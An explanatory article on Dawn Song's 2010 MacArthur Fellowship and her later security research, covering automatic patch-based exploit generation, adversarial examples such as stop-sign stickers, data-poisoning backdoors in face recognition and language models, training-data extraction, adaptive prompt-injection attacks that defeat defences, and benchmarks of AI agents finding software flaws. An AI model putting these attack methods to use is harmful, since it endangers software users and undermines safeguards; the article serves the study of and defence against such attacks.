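# Dawn Song's 2010 MacArthur Fellowship and later work on AI security

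## What did the MacArthur Foundation honour in 2010, and on what terms?

Dawn Song is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who became known for her work in computer security and later turned to the security and safety of artificial intelligence (AI). On September 28, 2010, the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a private philanthropy in Chicago, announced that she would receive a MacArthur Fellowship, an unrestricted award that journalists often call a "genius grant". She was 35 and an associate professor at Berkeley, where she had earned her doctorate, and she had taught at Carnegie Mellon University from 2002 to 2007. The Foundation honoured her research on how attackers break into ordinary software and how defenders can keep them out, and its citation does not mention AI.

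### The terms of the award

Song was one of 23 fellows that year, in a class that also included a stone carver and a high school physics teacher. According to the MacArthur Foundation's announcement (2010), each would receive $500,000 over five years, with no stipulations and no duty to report. Under the rules in the foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2010), the money came in quarterly instalments, and fellows could continue their current work, expand it or set off "in entirely new directions". The sum has since risen to $800,000, still paid over five years, according to the foundation's *MacArthur Fellows*.

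The programme grew out of a 1976 article by George Burch in the *American Heart Journal*. Burch wanted funders to find people with a genuine interest in exploring the unknown and leave them alone, free of grant applications, review committees and pressure to publish. Most research money instead comes through directed grants, which pay for a stated project or purpose.

Nobody could apply for the fellowship. The Foundation invited nominations from a continually changing group of anonymous nominators in many fields. Each nominator wrote a letter of a page or two, and staff then gathered expert evaluations and samples of the nominee's work. A committee of about 12 people, also anonymous, decided whom to recommend to the Foundation's board. It looked for a record of creative achievement and the promise of more, and gave particular weight to people whom the money would free to pursue their most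 innovative ideas. Even the fastest awards took about nine months from nomination, so someone must have nominated Song by about the end of 2009.

Song's published remarks about the award are few and general. In *Grad students show legislators how UC really works*, a 2011 column in Berkeley's graduate magazine, Cortén quoted her as saying that the fellowship would let her take a less travelled path and "explore new territory that other people have not walked". She did not specify the territory, but the column said her laboratory was working on a more powerful version of its existing security tools and on extending them to networked medical devices. Elizabeth Shestak, writing for Carnegie Mellon in April 2011, reported that the Foundation's call came during lunch and that Song preferred to talk about beauty in science and engineering. Fortune's March 2011 profile of Song discussed plans for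 privacy technology and commercial versions of the security tools.

The economist Emmanuel Saez, another Berkeley fellow of 2010, was more definite about the money. *East Bay MacArthur Fellows discuss their six-figure ideas* (Fancher, 2012) reports that he told a library event in Lafayette, California, that it would pay for additional studies and for students to assist with them. Song spoke at the same event about malicious links and protecting data in the cloud, but Fancher reported nothing from her about spending. There appears to be no public statement by Song from 2010 to 2012 about how she used the $500,000 or meant to use it, and there is no official account because the Foundation asked for no reports. The plans described in the four articles do not include machine learning.

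### One filter for every attack on a flaw

The MacArthur Foundation gives its reasons for choosing Song in a single paragraph, the citation in its *Dawn Song*. The citation contains three specific claims about her research but names no papers, so any match between a claim and a publication is an inference from content and dates.

The first claim is that Song looked for patterns common to "whole classes of security vulnerability" while others looked for individual programming errors. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make it do something its owner did not intend. For example, suppose a program copies an *n*-byte message into a space that holds 64 bytes. If the program never checks *n*, a longer message overwrites neighbouring memory. An exploit is an input that takes advantage of the flaw, here a message of more than 64 bytes. A patch is a change that repairs the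 flaw, here an added check that *n* is at most 64.

Defenders commonly blocked attacks by their appearance. If the first attack on this program consisted of 80 letter As, they wrote a filter for 80 letter As, and the attacker switched to Bs. But every attack on the flaw has to fail the check in the patch, so a filter that drops any message with *n* above 64 stops all of them, including those nobody has written yet. The same condition is just as useful to an attacker, who can learn from the patch what kind of message will harm an unpatched machine.

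The defender's half of this idea is the subject of a paper that Song wrote with four colleagues, and it is the likeliest basis for the first claim. Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, defined a vulnerability as a pair (*P*, *c*), where *P* is a program and *c* is a condition that marks its execution as unsafe. The inputs that exploit the vulnerability then form a set:

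*L*(*P*, *c*) = { *x* : running *P* on *x* satisfies *c* }

In security, a signature is a filtering rule that classifies inputs as exploits or harmless without running the program. A perfect signature flags every member of *L* and nothing else. For the 64-byte program, *L* is the set of messages with *n* above 64.

Real programs have loops and many branching paths, which force a trade-off between a signature's accuracy and its running time. Brumley and colleagues compared three kinds of signature. The first is a cut-down copy of the program with the unsafe condition built in, which can be exact but may run forever on some inputs. The second is a logical formula in which each loop runs only a fixed number of times, so the check always finishes but may miss attacks. The third is a regular expression, a kind of text pattern that filters already used. It is fast, but it cannot verify a checksum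 or compare two numbers inside a message. When a signature had to be imperfect, the team preferred missing some attacks to blocking legitimate traffic.

Their prototype needed only one sample exploit. It traced the path the sample took through the program, built a signature for that path, and then improved it by adding other paths to the same flaw. This also avoided a weakness of filters that learn patterns from attack samples, which is that an attacker can plant misleading features in the samples. Song and others studied this problem separately in 2006.

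In 2009, Caballero, Liang and colleagues, including Song, wrote that existing methods of generating signatures had limited coverage and that attackers could often evade the signatures by slightly varying their attacks. They offered a tool called Elcano to capture more of the paths to a vulnerability. The Foundation's phrase about protecting against "an entire set of potential security threats" therefore describes the aim of the research better than what the 2006 prototype could guarantee.

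The citation and the paper also differ on method. According to the Foundation, Song analysed the code of the "disruptive software", but Brumley and colleagues analysed the program under attack and used the exploit only to find the flaw. The Foundation may have been referring to the group's wider work, which included studying malicious programs.

### Reading programs without their source code

BitBlaze combined much of that wider work in a set of tools for binary analysis, which means working out what a program does from its machine code alone. Companies rarely publish the source code of commercial software, and the writers of malicious software have good reason to hide theirs. *Crash analysis with BitBlaze* (Miller, Caballero and colleagues, 2010), a white paper that Song co-wrote two months before the award, explained why the task is hard. Processors have hundreds of instructions, many with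 side effects that the code does not spell out; the manuals for one common family weighed over 11 pounds. Machine code also lacks most of the structure that programmers rely on. It has memory but no buffers, so the "64-byte space" of the toy example exists only in the source code. An analyst has to infer that there was a boundary before concluding that a message crossed it.

BitBlaze had three main parts. Vine translated machine instructions into a small, precisely defined language that made every side effect explicit, so researchers could write an analysis once and apply it to different processors. TEMU ran and monitored an entire computer system, tracking which data in memory had come from an outside input. Rudder and two related tools treated the input as an unknown and collected the conditions it must meet for the program to follow a given path. They then used a solver, a program that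 finds values satisfying a formula, to find an input that would take the program down a new path.

Miller and colleagues used BitBlaze to investigate backlogs of program crashes. Testers can crash a program thousands of times by feeding it randomly altered files, but few of the crashes are useful to an attacker. One researcher had produced about 200,000 crashes in Microsoft Word, sorted them into 61 groups, and learned that four represented critical vulnerabilities. BitBlaze let an analyst trace a crash back to the bytes of the file that caused it, which helped to show whether an attacker could control the result. However, recording a run took far longer than using the sorting tools of the time, which were nearly instant.

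BitBlaze was well known before the Foundation's decision. Naone (2009), in *Dawn Song*, a profile for *MIT Technology Review*, quoted Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University calling the platform "a giant step forward" and reported that Google's Chrome browser already used technology from Song's research. Song led the BitBlaze project, but like most of this research, it was a team effort. Miller and colleagues credited 13 other current and former members with contributing to the software they described.

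### Patches as templates for attacks

In its second claim, the Foundation credited Song with a "surprising consequence" of the same approach: an algorithm can use software patches as templates to generate new attacks. This claim closely matches the research. Song's slides, *BitBlaze Binary Analysis for Computer Security*, list automatic patch-based exploit generation as a sample application of the platform. In the 2008 paper *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues asked whether a computer could compare the old and new versions of a program, with no description of the flaw, and produce an input that exploited the old one.

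Their method followed the logic of the 64-byte example. An existing tool compared the two versions and listed the checks that the patch had added. For each new check, the system built a formula describing the inputs that would reach the check and fail it, and a solver searched for such an input. The team then ran the unpatched program on that input to see whether it misbehaved, which filtered out changes unrelated to security.

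The hard part was choosing which paths through the program the formula should cover. A formula built from one recorded run was small and quick to solve, but sometimes no input on that path could fail the check. Covering every path to the check could exhaust the solver's memory. The team's new technique followed a recorded run part of the way and considered all the paths from there on. It was the only method that worked on two of the five Microsoft programs in the experiment. The times below, in seconds, are for the fastest method that worked on each program.

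| Program component | Type of flaw | Comparing versions | Generating the exploit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server filter | Exposure of protected files | 16.60 | 11.57 | 28.17 |
| Windows graphics | Integer overflow | 109.00 | 10.34 | 119.34 |
| PNG image handling | Buffer overflow | 27.05 | 104.28 | 131.33 |
| Network group messaging | Endless loop that freezes the system | 157.08 | 29.07 | 186.15 |
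| Memory routine reachable through Internet Explorer | Integer overflow | 371.90 | 5.68 | 377.58 |

For three of the five flaws, Brumley and colleagues knew of no earlier public exploit. The times somewhat understate the total work, because they cover only the check that turned out to matter. The team assumed that an attacker with many machines could try all the new checks at once. The method applied only to flaws that a patch repairs by adding a check on the input. If the programmer in the toy example had enlarged the 64-byte space instead, there would have been no new check to work from.

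Practitioners disputed the result's significance. The security firm Errata Security, in *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), called the paper overstated, arguing that its "exploit" was not a working exploit and that the system automated only one of the many steps needed to make one. Dale Peterson, in *automatic patch based exploit generation* (2008), pointed out that researchers already took Microsoft's monthly patches apart by hand. Peterson saw the automation as the new part.

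Errata Security was right about the definition. Brumley and colleagues counted as an exploit any input that made a program violate a stated safety rule, and several of their inputs at first only crashed the program. But the objection goes too far if it suggests that the inputs were harmless. One exposed files that the web server should have protected, and another froze the whole machine. In the other three cases, the team eventually took control of the program, but only by repeating the attack until the memory layout happened to suit it. The experiment showed that, for some flaws, a computer could do a skilled and time-consuming part of building an attack in minutes, though finishing the attack still took further work.

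That raised a problem with how companies distributed patches. Earlier measurements had shown that it took about 24 hours for 80% of the machines using Windows Update to check for a new patch. An attacker who was among the first to receive it could therefore have an exploit ready while most machines were still exposed. In earlier attacks, fast-spreading worms had reached most vulnerable machines within minutes. Brumley and colleagues concluded that defenders should treat anyone who has a patch as "armed with an exploit".

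They proposed three remedies and found difficulties with each. A company could disguise its changes, but a better comparison tool might still find them, and the altered code might run more slowly. It could send out encrypted patches and release a short key once most machines had a copy, but this would delay the repair for everyone and do little for machines that were offline. Or it could have users' computers pass patches to one another to spread them faster, but this might still be too slow.

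The Foundation went further than the paper when it wrote in its citation that the generated attacks could "sometimes even circumvent the repair". Brumley and colleagues had sought only inputs that were unsafe for the old program and safe for the patched one, which excluded such attacks. Either the Foundation was drawing on other work or it overstated the finding.

### Protecting data after other defences fail

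The Foundation's third claim, about cryptography, was that Song had helped to develop an efficient algorithm that protects the most sensitive information even after an attacker has got past a system's first defences. This plausibly refers to work she did as a graduate student, published in *Practical Techniques for Searches on Encrypted Data* (Song, Wagner and Perrig, 2000). The paper dealt with a user who keeps email on an untrusted server. Encryption hides the messages from the server but ordinarily also prevents the server from searching them, so the user would have to download everything to find one message marked "Urgent".

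Song and colleagues solved this by hiding a test inside the encryption. The user divides a document into words of equal length and combines each word *W* with a random-looking mask *T* using the bitwise exclusive-or operation (XOR), which undoes itself when applied twice. The stored text is *C* = *W* ⊕ *T*. The last *m* bits of the mask are a function of the bits before them, and computing that function requires a secret key. To search for a word, the user gives the server the word and its key. The server XORs the word with each piece of stored text and checks whether the last *m* bits of the result match the function of the earlier bits. If the stored word is the one being searched for, the result is the mask, so they match. Otherwise, they match only by chance, with a probability of about 1 in 2 to the power *m*. If *m* is 20, a search through a million words will produce about one false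 match, which the user can discard after decrypting it.

In the final version of the scheme, each key depends on the word it is for, so permission to search for one word does not extend to any other. The user also encrypts the word before sending it, so the search does not reveal the word to the server. Song and colleagues proved that the scheme reveals nothing about the text to the server beyond the search result, provided that the standard cryptographic components are secure. The number of operations grows only in proportion to the length of the document.

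The scheme fits the Foundation's description because a server taken over by an intruder is in effect an untrusted server, and the data on it would stay unreadable. It is still the loosest of the three matches, since "an efficient algorithm" for protecting sensitive data could refer to many results in cryptography. Public money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the National Science Foundation and the United States Postal Service supported the paper. Directed grants from the National Science Foundation, the US Army Research Office, a South Korean ministry and others also supported the patch research eight years later, and similar grants later supported Song's work on AI.

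## How did the research move from software to machine learning?

Song first worked on machine learning in 2005, five years before the fellowship, as a way to filter attacks on software. She and two colleagues built a system that learned to recognise computer worms, and a year later they showed how a worm's author could mislead it. Some years later she took up deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Much of that work studied what an attacker could make a neural network do, as her earlier research had done for ordinary programs.

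### Learning to recognise worms

A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by exploiting a vulnerability in each. A polymorphic worm re-encodes itself for every new victim, which defeats a filter that looks for one long string of bytes. In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) observed that some of the bytes usually cannot change. A worm that attacks a web server has to send something the server will accept as a web request, and it often has to overwrite an address in memory with one of the few values that work. These fixed fragments are short, and each may appear in innocent traffic, but the combination is rare.

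Polygraph compared suspicious traffic with innocent traffic and produced a signature from the fragments that distinguished the two. The simplest signature required a message to contain every fragment that the suspicious samples shared, and a stricter kind also required the fragments to be in the right order. A third kind, a naive Bayes classifier, scored each fragment by how much more often it occurred in worms than in innocent traffic and flagged any message whose total score passed a threshold.

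In a test with an attack on the Apache web server, the best single-fragment signature caused false alarms on about 10 of 125,301 network flows. A signature that combined fragments in any order caused three false alarms, and one that required them in a set order caused one. None of these signatures missed a worm, and three samples of the worm were enough to produce them.

That test relied on the assumption that the worm's author would not try to interfere with the learning. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) dropped this assumption in *Paragraph*. Their attacker sends only real worms, and the defender labels every one correctly, but the worms carry useless fragments included only to mislead.

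Suppose the first copies of the worm all contain the same 400 planted fragments. Polygraph puts all 400 into the signature, because every sample has them. The attacker then leaves one out, and the new copies no longer match. Once the defender catches one of these copies and updates the signature, the attacker leaves out another fragment. In the worst case, the filter stops nothing until the defender has collected 400 samples. The fragments need not make the worm longer. The exploit the team tested already contained 800 bytes of padding, enough for 400 two-byte fragments.

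A second version of the attack works even if the attacker cannot tell when the defender has updated the filter. Each copy of the worm includes each of *α* planted fragments with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about *αp*^*s* of the fragments will have appeared in every sample by chance and entered the signature. A new copy gets caught only if it happens to contain all of those, so the expected share of worms that the filter misses is:

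*F*(*s*) = 1 − *p*^(*αp*^*s*)

With 400 planted fragments and *p* = 0.995, about 147 remain in the signature after 200 samples, and the filter misses 52% of worms.

The team simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a defender who watched 1,000 addresses and could update every filter instantly. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines before the defender collected the five samples the simulation required for a correct signature. A worm that dropped its planted fragments one at a time infected 330,000 by that point, and the random version infected 305,000. Real defenders would do worse, since they cannot update every filter at once.

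The naive Bayes classifier resisted both attacks but failed against another, in which the attacker takes fragments from an uncommon type of legitimate request and puts a few in each worm. Legitimate requests of that type contain all the fragments, so they score higher than the worms. The defender must either block those requests or let every worm through.

The labels were already correct, so more careful labelling would not have helped. Newsome and colleagues suggested one remedy, which was to work out what the fragments do instead of treating samples as "bags of bits". Song's research on vulnerability-based signatures took a similar approach by analysing the program under attack. Venkataraman, Blum and Song then studied the general case in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), deriving lower bounds on how quickly any pattern-extracting algorithm of this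 kind can arrive at a correct signature when an adversary interferes.

Song was studying attacks on learning systems well before September 2010, but those systems applied simple statistical methods to strings of bytes in order to stop worms. By her own account, her later interest in deep learning had another source.

### Song's account of the change

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, interviewed Song for *Heroes of Deep Learning*, which the company posted in September 2018. Song recalled that one of her first questions was how to "build great representations". A representation is a network's internal description of its data, such as the edges and shapes it detects in an image before identifying what the image shows. According to the company's summary, she designed her own reading programme on the subject. The summary lists the MacArthur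 Fellowship among her awards but does not connect it with the reading.

Song gave a fuller account of her motives in episode 95 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, published in May 2020. She said that building intelligent machines had always fascinated her, and that when she changed fields she saw it as the purpose of her life. She concentrated on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them, and program synthesis, which means getting computers to write programs. She called program synthesis a "perfect playground" for building intelligent machines. Her group began with simple programs of the form "if this happens, do that" and moved on to database queries and programs with loops.

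Song did not mention the fellowship to Fridman, or say that free time or unrestricted money had made the change possible. She also did not mention it in an August 2018 interview with the organisers of a security conference (Iskander's *Professor Dawn Song*). In that interview, she said that security is always the security of something else, such as an operating system or a network. On that view, a security researcher can take up machine learning as a new thing to protect without leaving the field.

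The only public link between the award and a broadening of her research comes from the show notes for a December 2025 episode of ACM ByteCast. According to the notes, Song described how the fellowship and other honours "enabled her to pursue impactful multidisciplinary research". The podcast's producers chose that wording, and they credit several honours together and do not identify the research as AI.

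None of these accounts gives a year for the change, but her publications narrow it down. In *Recognizing Functions in Binaries with Neural Networks* (2015), Shin, Song and Moazzezi trained neural networks to find where functions begin and end in machine code, a standard task in binary analysis. Song was therefore using neural networks before her five-year fellowship ended, and she first used them on the kind of problem for which the Foundation had honoured her. Papers on attacking neural networks followed from 2016.

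### Small changes that fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the model and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

The limit *ε* keeps the change small, for instance by allowing no pixel's value to change by more than 1% of its range. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label and minimises the loss for that label instead.

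Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. Raising every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount increases the total by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10. That could easily change the answer, even though no single pixel has visibly changed. Szegedy and colleagues had reported adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, before Song's group began working in the field.

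To solve the problem directly, an attacker needs the model's internal parameters, which companies usually keep secret. Liu, Chen and colleagues, including Song, studied a way around this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They made adversarial images using models they could inspect, then tested them on other models. Images designed to produce any wrong answer often worked on the other models, but those designed to produce a particular wrong answer rarely did. The team therefore looked for one change that fooled several known models at once, on the theory that it would be more likely to fool an unknown one.

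They tested this on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose model and training data they had never seen. The service gave labels unrelated to the true content for 76% of the targeted images made with several models and 57% of those made with one. It gave a label close to the attacker's choice for 18% and 2% respectively. Keeping the model and data secret was therefore a poor defence against attackers who wanted any error, though it worked better against those who wanted a specific one.

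Song told Fridman about a later case in which her students and collaborators sent queries to Google Translate, used the answers to train an imitation of it, and then looked for weaknesses in the imitation. Changing "six Fahrenheit" to "seven Fahrenheit" in an English sentence meant the imitation gave 21 degrees Celsius in its German translation, and the same change also worked on Google Translate.

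### Stop signs

An attacker who edits a digital image can change any pixel, but one who tampers with a road sign can change only the sign. The camera also sees the sign from many distances and angles, and a change that is too faint will not show up in the image. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, including Song, built these constraints into the optimisation in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They confined the change to the sign's surface, penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce, and minimised the average loss over many views of the sign.

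The research produced a set of black and white stickers for a real stop sign, meant to make a classifier label the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier did so in 100% of the photographs taken in laboratory conditions and 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a moving car. The Science Museum in London later exhibited some of the signs.

The team knew the parameters of the classifier, which only had to label pictures of signs. A self-driving car also has to find the sign in the scene, and it may combine the camera with maps and other sensors. Fridman raised this objection with Song, comparing the demonstrations to opening a safe with unlimited time. He also said that Elon Musk had dismissed the danger to Tesla's cars. Song answered that she was "100% confident" that an attack on a real car was feasible, and that whether anyone would carry one out was a separate question. She added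 that self-driving cars already made bad decisions without any attacker. Those decisions are evidence that the systems were fragile, but they do not show that an attacker could reliably cause a chosen error on a public road.

### Why the defences kept failing

A programmer can often patch a software vulnerability by adding a missing check, but a neural network has no corresponding line of code to repair. Song described most of the defences of the time as "patchwork" of limited effectiveness. *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (2017), by He, Wei and colleagues including Song, tested researchers' hope that several weak defences might add up to a strong one. It examined three combinations, two of them made up of defences designed to work together. In each case, an attacker who knew about the whole combination could still find small changes to an input that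 got past it.

Song had more hope for checks that exploit the structure of a task. One of her group's papers describes a defence for systems that label every pixel of a scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The defence picks two overlapping patches of the image at random and has the system label each separately. The two sets of labels mostly agree in the overlap on normal images, but tend not to on adversarial ones. Attackers cannot know in advance which patches the defence will pick, so they must fool the system consistently everywhere. Song told Fridman that her group had tried hard to defeat this defence and found it very effective, but she still thought attackers were winning overall.

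Attackers were still defeating defences in 2025, when the main targets had become chatbots and AI agents. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompts that make language models break their rules or obey instructions hidden in a document. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had let through almost no attacks. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In 2017, He and colleagues had already argued that a defence must be tested against an attacker who knows how it works.

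Models can also fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Song studied this problem with Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which they wrote with three others, collected 7,500 unaltered photographs that a standard image classifier got wrong. Another well-known model, which was not used to select the photographs, labelled only about 2% of them correctly. Song and Hendrycks, the first author, also wrote *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) with five others. It introduced MMLU, a test of knowledge with four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. MMLU became a standard measure of progress in language models, but leading models later scored about 90%, so it was no longer much use for comparing them.

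### Hidden triggers in the training data

*Paragraph* had shown that an attacker could stop a system from learning the right rule. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues, including Song, taught a model an extra rule of the attacker's choosing. They used data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from so that it later misbehaves. The extra rule was a backdoor, which causes misbehaviour only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker.

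In their example, an attacker targets a face recognition system by adding pictures of various people wearing a particular pair of glasses to the training data, all labelled with the name of one person, such as an employee with access to a building. The model learns to associate the glasses with that name and then identifies anyone wearing them as the employee. It still recognises people without the glasses correctly, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the attack. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model or the rest of the training data. With about 50 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

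People inspecting the training data might not catch the attack either. Song told Fridman that her group could blend the glasses into the training pictures so faintly that a person would struggle to notice them. The group also tested the attack with people wearing real glasses in front of a camera.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that larger training sets did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents on language models. About 250 such documents planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The main backdoor they tested only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment does not show whether so few documents could plant a more complicated and dangerous behaviour.

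### Secrets that models memorise

The attacks so far make a model give wrong answers. A model can also give away too much, by repeating private information from its training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues, including Song, found a way to measure this risk in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They inserted a made-up secret into the training text, such as "the random number is" followed by nine digits. After training, they ranked all the possible secrets by how likely the model considered each one. If *R* is the set of possible secrets, the exposure of a secret *s* is:

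exposure(*s*) = log₂|*R*| − log₂ rank(*s*)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the inserted number ranks first, log₂ of its rank is 0 and its exposure is 29.9 bits, so an attacker who searches for the model's most likely number will find it. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 19.9 bits, and the attacker has a thousand candidates to try. A number that the model has not memorised should rank near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

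The team also trained a language model on the emails of the failed energy company Enron, which include some employees' real credit card and social security numbers. By querying the model, they recovered three of these numbers in under an hour. Memorisation began early in training, before the usual signs of overfitting appeared, and the standard techniques against overfitting did not prevent it.

Differential privacy worked much better. This method limits how much any one training example can influence the model and adds random noise during training. Song told Fridman that the team's attacks no longer worked on a model trained this way, and that the model was about as useful as one trained normally.

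In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, again including Song, moved from a model they had trained themselves to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released. They recovered, word for word, more than 600 passages of its training text, including one person's name, address and phone number.

Later models memorised far longer texts. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost in full, but not most of the books they tested. Companies' safeguards do not always stop models from reproducing such text. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and obtained nearly complete copies of some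 books. Famous books probably occur many times in the training data, in whole or in quotation, which makes them easier to memorise than a credit card number that occurs once. The two studies are therefore more relevant to copyright than to the risk to any one person's secrets.

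## What has Song's work on advanced AI found, and what policy does Song favour?

Song's recent research covers attacks by AI models as well as attacks on them. Her group has shown that AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a command line) can find and trigger flaws in widely distributed software, often for a few dollars. Song expects this ability to help attackers more than defenders in the near term. As a remedy, she prefers software that comes with a mathematical proof of its security. She has also called for AI policy based on scientific evidence.

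### Testing agents on real flaws

*CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark from Song's group, contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the agent receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw when the program runs. For the 64-byte program in the earlier example, the description might mention a missing length check, and a message of 65 bytes or more could serve as the proof of concept. The real tasks are harder because the faulty code may be deep inside a large project, and the input has to get through all the code that runs before it.

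Song's group had used formulas and solvers on similar problems in its research on patches. In 2016 her team also competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which machines found, exploited and patched flaws without human help.

The best combinations of agent and model in the original *CyberGym* tests succeeded on about 20% of the tasks, or roughly 300 flaws. In a November talk, *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, Song (2025) described how quickly the scores were rising. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 solved around 18% of the tasks in late spring, and Sonnet 4.5, released in September, solved around 28%. Those figures are for one attempt per task. When Anthropic allowed 30 attempts, its agents' success rate rose to about 67%.

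The last figure implies that the agent solves some tasks easily and others rarely or never. If each attempt had an independent 28% chance of success on every task, 30 attempts would solve more than 99.9% of them. The higher score may matter more to an attacker, who loses little from a failed attempt and can use a computer to check whether an input made the program crash.

A model may have read about known flaws in training, which makes them a weaker test. The group's agents also found 34 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, and 18 old patches that had not fully fixed their flaws. Developers had tested much of this software for years by feeding it randomly altered inputs. Other teams were getting similar results. Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 zero-days in open-source software in the summer of 2025, according to *The AI Security Landscape*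 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

Errata Security's objection to the 2008 patch research also applies here, because an input that triggers a flaw is not yet a working attack. Newer tests measure the later steps, and models have improved at those too. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) collects results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. On ExploitBench, which requires working exploits, the model scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute found that it solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

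*CyberGym* mainly tests a skill that attackers and defenders share. Two other benchmarks that Song worked on also test repair. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) used 920 vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects to test whether agents could discover a flaw, prove it exists and then patch it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could detect, exploit or patch flaws, mostly in web applications. It assigned monetary values to these tasks using 40 real bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

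Song said that agents could already solve many of the *BountyBench* tasks, for rewards in the tens of thousands of dollars. The size of a reward is a useful measure of the work's value to a software company, but it measures danger less well because a flaw with a small reward can still cause great damage to the software's users.

### Why attackers may gain first

Song's group surveyed hundreds of articles to compare the effects of AI at each stage of attack and defence. Researchers and companies were already using AI to test software for flaws and to detect intrusions. They had made much less progress on using it to produce repairs, and the group found no work devoted to using it to install them. AI was therefore speeding up the discovery of flaws more than their removal.

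Many of the techniques also work for both attackers and defenders. Developers and intruders can use the same tool to find flaws, and a model that can write patches and tests has many of the skills needed to write exploits. The group called these overlaps "equivalence classes". An overlap alone would help both sides equally, so the argument depends on differences in what each side must do with the same tool.

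One difference is that mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and can try again after a failure, while a defender has to deal with all the flaws and can break the system with a bad patch. Attackers can therefore use an unreliable AI model sooner than defenders can.

Patches also take time to reach the machines that need them, and some old systems never receive them. Staff have to test each patch, resolve conflicts with other software and install it without interrupting work. Song cited an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to deploy a patch. Meanwhile, an attacker can study it, as Song and her colleagues had shown in 2008.

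The group also hypothesised that defenders may miss flaws that attackers find in the same program, because AI models behave somewhat randomly. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 20 at random. On average, the defender will have found only 4 of the attacker's 20, and even a defender who finds 80 will leave the attacker with 4. If both sides tend to find the same easy flaws, however, a defender who searches first will do much better.

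A simple economic model expresses the incentives. Let *V* be the value of a target, *C*_A the cost of attacking it, *C*_D the cost of defending it and *p* the probability that an attack succeeds. The attacker's expected profit is:

*pV* − *C*_A

An attack is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*_A/*V*. If the target is worth $100,000 and an attack costs $20,000, the attacker needs a better than 20% chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the threshold falls to 2%, and many targets that were not worth attacking become profitable. The defender's expected loss is *pV* + *C*_D. In this model, an undefended target is certain to be lost, so defence is worthwhile only while *p* is less than 1 − *C*_D/*V*.

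The group concluded that *p* would probably rise at first, even if both sides spent more. But this follows from its assumption that an extra dollar will, for a time, help attackers more than defenders. The support for that assumption comes from the practical differences above, not from the model.

The group also surveyed AI and security researchers and practitioners, whose prevailing view was that AI would continue to benefit attackers more, but that the gap would narrow. Other experts have since reached similar conclusions. In *AI Will Elevate Near Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the National Academies judged that advances in AI were likely to favour attackers in the near term. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 57% of experts said that AI was helping attackers more in the near term, while more than 80% thought it very likely to improve every defensive capability they were asked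 about. These judgements are informed, but many of the experts were probably relying on the same few arguments and incidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

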